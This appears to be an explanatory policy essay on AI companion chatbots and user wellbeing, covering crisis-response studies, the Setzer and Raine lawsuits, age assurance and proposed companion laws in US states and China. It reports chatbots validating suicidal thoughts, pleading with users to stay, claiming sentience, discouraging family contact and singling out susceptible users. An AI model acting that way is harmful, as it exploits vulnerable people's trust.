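Even the two safest models had at least one harmful label in almost half of their conversations, though these were mostly isolated lapses. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as Replika, so whether a product is marketed as a companion is a poor guide to how it treats someone in crisis. This is a reason to be wary of exemptions by product type. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state chatbot rules.

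Recognising the danger was not enough to prevent harm. Grok's replies showed that it had recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet nearly the same share of them had five or more harmful labels. The companion apps often listened without judging, but their crisis referral rate was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants.

The companion apps also did worse when the danger was greater. Replika averaged 6 harmful labels with users who had no plan and 18 with users who had one, while Best Friend's average rose from 10.6 to 21.2. GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Results were worst with the elderly widow who had a plan. The companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful labels with her, and the general assistants averaged 7.7.

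The ranking is more reliable than the exact counts. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the labels that GPT-5.4 gave to particular replies, and two disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care". GPT-5.4 may also have applied labels more readily when a user mentioned a plan. Bias towards OpenAI's model can't explain the ranking, because Claude scored better than GPT-5.5.

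Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since late November 2025, so the results for the two teenagers show only what could happen to a teenager who gets past that barrier. Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' failures structural, but acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether hidden instructions, training or some other part of the design is responsible.

### Distress over several weeks

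Most distress is less acute, and people may bring it to a companion many times. Chu and colleagues examined about 47,000 turns of real conversation from 531 chats. Users donated 98 chats from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. The other 386 came from an earlier study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that had a memory of previous sessions and was built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

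The researchers sorted users' messages into five kinds and the chatbots' replies into seven. They then estimated each chatbot's response policy:

response policy = probability of each kind of reply, given the kind of message the user has just sent

To do this, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the preferences that would best explain it. Overall, the method predicted replies about as well as simple counting, and it did better for rare kinds of message.

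When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly responded with follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, probably because the chats involved many characters.

Replika therefore appears attentive in these chats, but it was dangerous in the simulated crises. Both results can be right because Chu and colleagues recorded what kind of reply a user got, not how good it was. A friendly question that helps someone after a bad day at work is far from enough for someone with a suicide plan.

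Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question about inner distress fell by about 8 points a week, or some 25 points between the first week and the last. It also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere. The mix of messages users sent stayed much the same. The chatbot may have asked less because it remembered more, which would be harmless, but a user could also experience the change as a friend losing interest.

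When an outside event had upset them, people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness also got fewer questions from GPT-4.1, by 27 points. Replika, by contrast, asked high-risk users more questions about inner distress and agreed less with their beliefs. The researchers treat all these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small. An operator with millions of users could easily check whether its most fragile customers get worse replies.

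### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had been struggling with his mental health, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the operator of Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*).

Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, whose replies he may have taken as encouragement to die. She also alleged that the companies failed to warn parents and used his personal data to hold his attention and so collect more data.

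Character Technologies responded that it cared "deeply about the safety of our users", in a statement reproduced by the Free Speech Center. In court it relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courthouse News reported that the company's lawyers compared the case to failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Her order therefore decided several legal questions provisionally but made no finding about how Setzer died:

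- The app counts as a product where a claim concerns its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it concerns the ideas the app expresses.
- By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm, so they could owe users a duty of care.
- Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", although the company could rely on its users' right to receive such speech.
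- Garcia could argue that the company had unjustly enriched itself. Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate payment for the boy's data.
- The claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress failed.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and he rejects the distinction between design and content, arguing that nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app does. The free-speech group FIRE objects in its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis was cursory.

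Goldman's objection works better against claims about a companion's pleading, which is hard to separate from its words, than against claims about an app's safety features. Whether an app has a button for reporting dangerous conversations does not depend on what its characters say.

The parties agreed to settle Garcia's case before a trial could test her allegations or a higher court could resolve the dispute. On January 7, 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in principle to end her lawsuit and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

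### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to stop these conversations, but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

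OpenAI replied publicly in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It expressed sympathy for the family but said their complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. Its formal response included what it called "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

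The case is still open. California has grouped it with similar lawsuits from several counties before one San Francisco court, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026, Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, lawyers for the families told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could take years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

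States have begun to sue as well. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the two sets of claims.

Even if the families prove everything they allege, these cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death, because conversations that helped don't lead to lawsuits. They do show why a safeguard based only on the type of product or the type of user would be incomplete. Raine used a general assistant. Both boys belonged to a vulnerable group and, according to their parents, were also in a dangerous state.

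### The same signal can protect or exploit

A user may tell a companion that they are vulnerable, or a language model can infer it from the conversation, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it labelled messages and replies for Chu and colleagues. The model agreed with two human readers about as well as they agreed with each other. An operator can also consider when messages are sent, since a user who normally logs off at eleven but has written at four in the morning for three nights running is probably not sleeping.

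Most alarms about rare states are likely to be false, so the first response to one should do little harm if it is mistaken.

An AI companion that accurately detects when a user is vulnerable can use that information to protect or exploit them. Suppose it detects that a woman writing at 3 a.m. has just buried her mother. It could ask whether anyone is with her and hold back all sales offers until the next day, or it could offer her a $15 voice pack that sounds like an older woman who is proud of her.

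The offer might arise without anyone planning it. If Tansy's operator trains it on purchases, the model may learn that bereaved people buy at night. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, and it singled out the susceptible ones without instructions to do so.

Chu and colleagues warn that knowing how chatbots respond to vulnerability could help companies target vulnerable users. The concern is greater when an operator stores what it has learned. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the memory of such chatbots captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

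A rule that let operators use signs of vulnerability only to protect the user would reduce the danger. The operator could respond to such a sign by making the companion gentler or withdrawing an offer, but never by making an offer, raising a price, choosing an advertisement or sending a notification. The operator would also have to keep the sign out of any training aimed at sales or engagement, and delete the record of it after a few days.

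Deletion makes it harder to detect dangers that become visible only over weeks, and an operator that deletes everything can't tell whether its safeguards work. It could keep anonymous totals for that purpose. Users could also ask the companion to remember a history of depression, provided that the same one-way rule applied to that memory.

### Adults who want to be left alone

Adults who rely on a companion have reason to resent paternalism, which limits their choices for their own good. One of the donors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues said that her companion had helped to keep her alive. Nobody can check what would have happened to her without it, but many reports of harm are equally uncertain, so it would be odd to believe only the users who report harm.

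Much of the protection described so far isn't paternalistic, because it restricts the operator instead of the user. A woman loses no choices if Tansy is barred from selling her a mother's voice on the night of the funeral, since she can still ask for one in the morning. A midnight curfew, a daily time limit or a ban on romance would restrict her own choices, and the operator or the state would need much better evidence to justify it.

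The evidence for restrictions is weakest when they cover whole groups of adults. If an operator excluded everyone with a diagnosis of depression, it would shut out many people who manage their lives well and some who have few other sources of company. Others would hide the diagnosis to keep their accounts, so the companion would have less information about the users who most needed a careful answer. Restrictions on isolated older people would have similar faults and would also be insulting.

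Sudden withdrawal can itself do harm, as some Replika and Soulmate users found. A companion can also withdraw on a smaller scale within a conversation, if it detects a crisis, gives a phone number and then refuses to continue. Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies that relied heavily on referrals made people less motivated to seek help.

A companion can refer people to help and still talk with them. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a general assistant acknowledged the danger, asked about the user's immediate intentions, pointed to local crisis services and brought up the family's concern as a reason to stay alive. Such a conversation must not replace a doctor or a friend, so the companion should keep asking whether the user has contacted one. An operator that has to restrict someone's account should avoid doing so during a crisis.

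### Finding the children without identifying everyone

Almost everyone accepts more paternalism towards children than towards adults, but applying it requires operators to know which users are children. Age assurance methods range from checking a passport to estimating age from a face or from patterns of use, and operators have to check adults as well in order to identify the children.

The privacy risk of age checks is unusually high for AI companions. An adult who shows a passport to a wine shop reveals little else, but a companion's operator may also hold her intimate chats. If the operator keeps a copy of the passport, a thief or a future owner of the company could link those chats to her identity. Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown that such chats can be included in a sale.

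The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a reasonable case against checking every user's age. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag" that parents would set once on a phone or computer. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Operators would not have to collect more personal information, and adults would not have to prove their age.

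Ambrose also wants parental controls that are easy to find and understand, clear standards for AI services that act as licensed professionals, and specific measures for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. Ambrose opposes banning chatbots for all minors, setting legal limits on time spent with them, and describing heavy use as addiction. Ambrose is right that addiction is a stricter diagnosis than many campaigners suggest, but the advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is less convincing after the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

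A child flag's main weakness is that it depends on parents. It does nothing for a child who uses an old phone set up for an adult, or whose parents don't know the flag exists. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known of its dangers. A flag can help a parent in that position only if someone tells her about the risk first.

In the United States, it is also unclear when the government may require chatbots to check users' ages. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so Goldman's earlier argument that the First Amendment categorically prohibits the government from requiring them online no longer holds. But that case concerned sexual material, and it doesn't settle what a state may require of a chatbot that people also use for homework.

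### Protecting everyone by default

An operator can avoid many of these problems by giving everyone the least burdensome protections. It doesn't need to know a user's age or state of mind to let them say goodbye without pressing them to stay, to keep sales talk out of a conversation about a death, or to respond properly when they mention suicide. A user who didn't need these protections would only miss an offer or spend a few seconds explaining that a remark about suicide was a joke.

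The case for a safeguard weakens the more it harms other users. A ban on every dark story would protect some people in crisis, but it would also stop a novelist from writing a murder scene and a grieving man from describing what he saw. The operator should instead set a cautious default that adults can change. The operator needs strong evidence of an immediate threat to life before contacting a relative or the emergency services without the user's consent, because doing so can expose a secret or put someone in danger at home.

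This approach also makes age assurance less intrusive, because only people who ask for adult features such as sexual role-play would have to prove their age. Another company could do the check and tell the operator only that the user is over 18. Some teenagers would use a borrowed document to reach the adult features, but the companion would still have to respond properly if they said they wanted to die.

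## Rules of conduct for companions

A rule of conduct has to be specific enough for an outsider to show that a companion has broken it. Suppose an operator promises, "We put our users' wellbeing first." A companion that begs people to stay up talking doesn't clearly break this promise, because the operator can reply that lonely users benefit from company.

### Turning a promise into a rule

A checkable rule has four parts:

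- The trigger is the situation in which the rule applies.
- The forbidden act is what the companion or its operator must not do in that situation.
- The permitted alternatives are what they may do instead.
- The test is what an outsider does to look for failures, and how many failures amount to a breach.

To rewrite the promise about wellbeing, the operator first has to name something that wellbeing requires, such as being free to end a conversation. That could produce this rule:

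When a user, speaking as themselves, says they are leaving, the companion's next message must not plead, express hurt, ask for a reason or hint that it has something left to tell. It may say goodbye, give a reminder the user asked for, or ask about the user's safety if the conversation suggests a danger to life. To test compliance, an outside tester sends 200 varied goodbyes, and the companion breaches the rule if it gives more than two forbidden replies.

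The words "in their own voice" exclude goodbyes spoken by a character in a story. The test allows two failures because a language model's replies vary, and no operator with millions of users could guarantee that none will be bad. A limit of 1% is strict but achievable, since Flourish gave no manipulative replies in the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

The permitted alternatives matter as much as the ban. Without them, engineers trying to avoid breaking the ban might train the companion to answer every goodbye with the same cheerful line, even when a user has just written about wanting to die.

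Deciding how broadly to word the ban is harder. A list of banned phrases is easy to check, but a model that learns to avoid "Please don't go" may start writing "Did I do something wrong?" A ban on "emotional pressure" covers both phrases, but people will disagree about what else it covers. The rule above is meant to avoid both problems by naming four kinds of reply, and an operator could also publish examples of replies that pass and fail.

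### Rules for seven situations

The same form works for the other kinds of conduct that can turn a user's trust against them.

| Situation | Trigger | Forbidden | Still allowed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | The user says they are going, or asks to cancel | Pleading, hurt, demands for a reason, teasers | A farewell, a requested reminder, a safety question | Send varied goodbyes and cancellation requests |
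| Spending | The operator could earn money from something the companion mentions | Raising it unasked, or linking it to the companion's feelings | Answering a question about price; an offer from the operator outside the chat | Hold conversations in which the user never mentions buying anything, and count the offers |
| Secrecy | The user asks who will know about the chat, or mentions telling someone | Asking for secrecy, or promising more privacy than the operator gives | Explaining who can read the chat | Ask "Is this just between us?" in many ways and compare the answers with the privacy policy |
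| Human contact | The user mentions a friend, relative, partner or professional | Urging distance without a reason in what the user wrote, or claiming to understand the user better | Naming cruelty or danger that the user has described | Tell paired stories, one about a harmless friend and one about a violent partner |
| Claims to feelings | The user sincerely asks whether the companion is human or suffers | Claiming to be human, or to suffer when the user is away | A character's emotions inside a story | Ask during ordinary chat, during role-play and after long conversations |
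| Memory | The operator uses saved facts about health, grief or relationships | Using them for sales, prices, advertisements or notifications | Continuing a conversation; protecting the user | Compare two accounts that are identical except for one bereavement |
| Endings | The operator decides to close or substantially change a companion | Doing so without 60 days' notice and a working export, or selling gifts and annual plans after the announcement | An immediate change that removes a danger | Compare the dates, then download and open the export |

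Testing the rule on human contact requires paired stories that call for different responses. A simpler test would pass a companion that never criticised anyone, even though that companion would let down a woman whose partner hits her. With both stories, the test can detect an overcautious product as well as one that isolates users.

Testing the memory rule also requires comparing accounts, because a grieving user who receives an offer can't tell whether the operator chose her because of her grief. Testers can set up two matched accounts and mention a mother's death in only one. If that account repeatedly gets different offers, mentioning the death is probably the reason.

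The rule on feelings allows some emotional language. A companion can play a heartbroken character in a love story that an adult asks for, but it has to drop the role when the user sincerely asks whether it is lonely without them. Testers should also ask this question late in a long conversation, since the chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied claimed sentience more often in long conversations.

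The 60-day figure in the last rule is a judgment call. An operator could defend a different number, but it should commit to one before it gets into financial trouble.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026 and contains few rules about what a companion may say. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must disclose that it isn't. The operator also needs a published protocol for preventing suicide-related content and referring users to crisis services. Both duties cover users of all ages. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Under the bill's text, an injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

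SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, goes much further for children. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027, and independent auditors will later check whether operators comply. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 kinds of conduct that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Besides those in the table below, they include expressing romantic interest in a child, giving disproportionate praise, claiming a special understanding of the child and encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support.

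The act also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Persistent memory and push notifications are off, one session can last at most an hour, and a child can chat for at most two hours a day. For children aged 16 and over, operators may turn memory on by default if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures, for example by reinforcing earlier conversations on risky subjects.

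The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, sexual material, encouragement of self-harm and any reply that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The state's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. The state Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The governor signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

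China's rules on human-like AI services have applied since July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. A full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that many of the rules apply to users of every age. The table compares all three laws across the seven situations.

| Situation | California, SB 1119 (under 18) | New York, S9051B (under 18) | China (all ages) |
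|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often | No emotional appeals | The service must stop promptly on request and not prolong the conversation |
| Spending | No soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | No emotional appeals | No emotional manipulation into unreasonable decisions that harm the user |
| Secrecy | No encouraging the child to hide their use | No encouraging secrecy about the chats | No content that tricks users into revealing private information |
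| Human contact | No discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult | No encouraging isolation or avoidance of help | No inducing dependence that damages real relationships |
| Claims to feelings | No claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No suggestion of being human, alive or emotional | Users must know they are talking to an AI |
| Memory | Off by default | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Users can copy and delete chats; training on sensitive data needs separate consent |
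| Endings | No rule | No rule | Advance notice, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible |

China's rule on ending a conversation comes closest to a form that testers can check. It has a trigger (the user asks to exit by button, voice or keyword), a forbidden act (continuing the conversation to obstruct them) and a required response (stopping). A tester could check it in an afternoon. But the rule states no exception for a user who says goodbye in a suicidal crisis, so an operator has to reconcile it with a separate duty to intervene.

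California's rule on spending is narrow. It wouldn't cover a companion that claims to have been cold all week and wants a $3 scarf, because the companion hasn't said that the relationship depends on the purchase. Even if a court read the rule more broadly, a child's family could sue over financial harm only if it exceeded $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

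California and New York also assign responsibility differently. In California, an operator that takes reasonable measures complies even if its companion occasionally says something on the list. New York prohibits operators from providing a feature that ever generates the forbidden output, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Outsiders can more easily check compliance with New York's standard from conversations alone, but it is harsh on operators whose models make rare mistakes.

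SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, and most California acts take effect on January 1. The replacement duties start in July, so neither the old reminders nor the new protections seem to be compulsory for the first half of 2027.

### The other states

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

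Most of the remaining rules protect minors. Ten of the 12 laws included extra duties toward them, typically covering sexual content, emotional manipulation, tactics such as awarding points for continued use, and parental controls. New York was one of the two exceptions until it passed S9051B. Connecticut's law forbids offering minors a companion if the operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

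Adults have much less protection. Washington forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders at the start of a session and every three hours, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*. The law's self-harm protocol also covers all users. But Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that no American statute resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence in adults. Oregon and Washington address messages in which a companion pretends to feel abandoned, but only those sent to minors.

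### Whether adults should have the same rules

One argument for extending the rules to adults is that much of the evidence on manipulation concerns them. The participants in the farewell experiments were all adults, and so were the users who paid a companion to stop sulking or lost one without warning. In the simulated crises, the companion apps did worst with an elderly widow. The argument about exploitation doesn't depend on age either, because an attached adult also checks less and finds it hard to leave.

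Adults also do not always choose this kind of relationship. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people come to rely on general assistants by accident. For example, someone who asks for help with a tense email mentions how upset she is, gets a kind reply, and comes back the next time something goes wrong, without ever weighing the risks and accepting them.

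Adults who choose a companion have a strong argument against applying New York's list of prohibitions to everyone. Doing so would end relationships that help some people and harm nobody. Many of these adults want a romantic character that remembers last month's conversations and has opinions of its own, all of which the list forbids. Users also know better than legislators what their evenings would be like without their companions.

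China's experience shows how much such users can lose. Its rules don't ban virtual partners for adults, but Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all removed personas that users had made. In March 2026, Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users and Qwen had roughly 166 million. Just Security reported that some people were mourning personas modelled on dead relatives, and that smaller apps kept running. Some users may have moved to apps with weaker safeguards.

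Adults can reasonably want romance, memory, flattery or a four-hour conversation, so limits on these should apply only to children or be settings that adults control. Adults seem to have little reason to want a false promise of privacy, a sales pitch based on their grief or a companion that obstructs cancellation. Rules against that conduct restrict what operators gain from users' trust, and lawmakers should extend them to everyone. The rule against discouraging users from leaving a conversation needs an exception for adults who ask for a clingy character, but the exception should end when the user says goodbye a second time.

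Some adults will also get the protections meant for children. SB 1119 lets an operator skip age checks if it treats every user as a child. In New York, as the text reads, an operator may offer the features banned for children only to users it has determined are adults through an approved method, so an adult who refuses the check gets the restricted companion.

This is a poor substitute for rules written for adults. A New Yorker who proves her age because she wants a companion with opinions also loses the protection of the law's ban on encouraging isolation. Lawmakers could avoid this by separating features an adult may want from conduct that operators should never engage in.

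### What operators have promised

OpenAI's public commitments focus on teenagers and emergencies. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and says it reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. The company also cites its parental controls and break reminders. In cases of acute distress, OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts and, rarely, the police.

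The promise to reduce exposure has no threshold, so even a tiny reduction would fulfill it. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that some of the teen protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. OpenAI could keep this promise even if the group is right, which is a good reason to prefer a promise with a numerical threshold.

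OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage human contact when a user prefers the chatbot to real people, which is closer to a checkable rule. It has a trigger and a desired response, and outsiders could test it by writing messages that express this preference. It doesn't cover a chatbot that disparages the user's friends unprompted.

Character.AI bars children from open-ended chats, a simple commitment that a tester can check by registering as a 15-year-old. The test won't show how many children get in by lying about their age. The ban also doesn't protect adults. For them, the most useful commitment Character.AI and Replika could make is probably the rule on leaving, given how both apps did in the farewell audit.

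A commitment can be worded so loosely that it requires nothing. ByteDance sent Doubao users to its companion app Maoxiang, whose privacy policy of July 2026 says the platform "may" require age verification, according to Just Security. An operator could keep that commitment without ever checking anyone's age. By contrast, *Beijing Daily* found that only four personas were available in Maoxiang's mode for minors, all of them tutors or teachers. An operator could publish that limit as a rule, and anyone could check it by counting the personas.

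### Whether disclosures and reminders work

Legislators have relied heavily on rules that require telling users they are talking to software. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect this knowledge to make emotional dependence significantly less likely, but they offer no experiment in support.

Telling people that a reply comes from an AI seems to change how they take it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) that found, according to its title, that AI can help people feel heard but "an AI label diminishes this impact". People still seem to get most of the comfort, though. In the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were chatting with an AI got about two-thirds as much relief as those who thought it was a person, although the groups had different starting scores.

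People can also form a bond with an AI when they know it is one. Shi and colleagues report another result from the trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which participants knew they were using ChatGPT. Researchers asked participants at the start and end of the four-week trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
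|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Participants were randomly assigned their topics, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. But participants only reported what they would prefer, and they may not have acted on it. Preferring an AI for some conversations is also much weaker than dependence. Still, the shift occurred even though participants knew that ChatGPT was software.

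Disclosure is therefore most useful against impersonation. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the people who installed an app at a chatbot's request thought they were helping a human, and an honest label might have put them on guard. Someone who already knows she is talking to software would learn more from a notice about a message's purpose than from another reminder that software wrote it.

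Shi and colleagues propose warning new users that their preferences may shift, and notifying people when a conversation about a task turns into emotional support. They also propose periodic suggestions to talk to a friend and a cap on memory across emotional conversations. They tested none of these ideas. A notice that appears just as someone admits to being frightened could feel like a rebuff, so operators should test the notice on a small random group first.

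Break reminders can come too late or not at all. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, so a reminder after two or three hours of continuous use would rarely, if ever, have appeared, yet participants' preferences still changed. A person who talks to a companion for an hour and 50 minutes every morning and again every night would never see China's two-hour reminder.

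California's daily cap for children would apply to that pattern. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so the cap would rarely affect ordinary users there. It would matter more on a companion app where two hours a day is typical.

To find out whether a reminder helps, an operator could show it to a random half of its heavy users, then compare how many in each half log off, how soon they return and how many cut down over several months. It should test the companion's replies to the reminder in the same way, because a notice that suggests a break will do little if the character then asks the user to stay a bit longer.

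### Vague rules and blunt ones

Vague rules can do harm before anyone enforces them, because cautious companies drop whatever might be illegal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it is unclear under New York's law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) objected to an earlier version for similar reasons, saying it would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from technology they increasingly need.

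The final text supports part of this objection. A history tutor that plays Abraham Lincoln for a class of 12-year-olds suggests that it is a human character. A homework assistant that answers "Which of these two poems do you like better?" gives a personal opinion. The exemption for research and technical assistance applies only to chatbots that can't respond on other subjects, so most general assistants would not qualify.

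Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, recommend that China's rules include both a general definition of the regulated services and a list of examples. They also recommend that the rules consider users' mental state when identifying vulnerable people, rather than relying on so few criteria. Services that provide "continuing emotional interaction" are especially hard to identify, since a user can start confiding in a writing assistant without any change to the software.

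But a precise rule can still be a bad one. New York's 12-hour limit on personal information is one of the easiest provisions to check, but it could be dangerous because the law contains no exception for safety. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hurting herself, and on Wednesday asks what she could wear to a pool party to cover her arms. A chatbot that can't use Monday's message may suggest clothes without recognizing that she could be hiding injuries.

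California's act avoids this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. Its list of barred conduct also has an exception for giving children suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. These exceptions serve as permitted alternatives. New York's attorney general can make rules under S9051B and could use that power to publish examples, including the questions a chatbot may ask a child who seems to be in danger.

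### Free speech

Rules about what a companion may say face a constitutional objection in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and the Garcia case ended without an answer. 段 and colleagues conclude from the early ruling in that case only that AI companies can't assume a First Amendment defense will defeat a claim about a defective product.

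This objection is stronger against some of the seven rules than others. The rules on memory and endings mostly govern how the operator handles data, notice and exports. The rule on spending concerns sales, and American courts protect misleading commercial claims much less than other speech. A ban on telling adults "I missed you" would be the most vulnerable, because the government would be forbidding words that some users want to hear.

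Lawmakers can reduce the risk by regulating what the operator does, rather than what the companion says, where this achieves the same end. For example, a law could require a cancellation button that works without any conversation. Users could then leave without the companion's permission, and a court would have no disputed statement to consider. The companion could still plead with users to stay during ordinary conversations, so this would solve only part of the problem.

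### Suing under consumer-protection law

States can act without a companion law, because their consumer-protection statutes already forbid unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC, an American privacy group, stresses that no law exempts AI. These statutes protect adults as well as children and apply to general assistants, so they cover much of what companion laws leave out.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state argues that the company built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" in order to raise engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). On June 12, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and older people, and how sycophantic ChatGPT is (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar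 IPO Filing*).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. The rules on secrecy and human contact address the same conduct.

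OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are better than those of many rivals, and that it wants policies covering the whole industry. AsiaOne notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before OpenAI released the teen version in August, though the states doubt that the newer product is any safer. No court has yet tested the claims. The suits also include claims that OpenAI released AI agents that hacked other companies, so a court could decide the suits without ruling on whether OpenAI exploited users' trust.

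These cases can cost companies far more than the fines in a companion law. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states was worth $18 billion, according to AsiaOne. China's rules cap fines at about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), although regulators there can also suspend a service.

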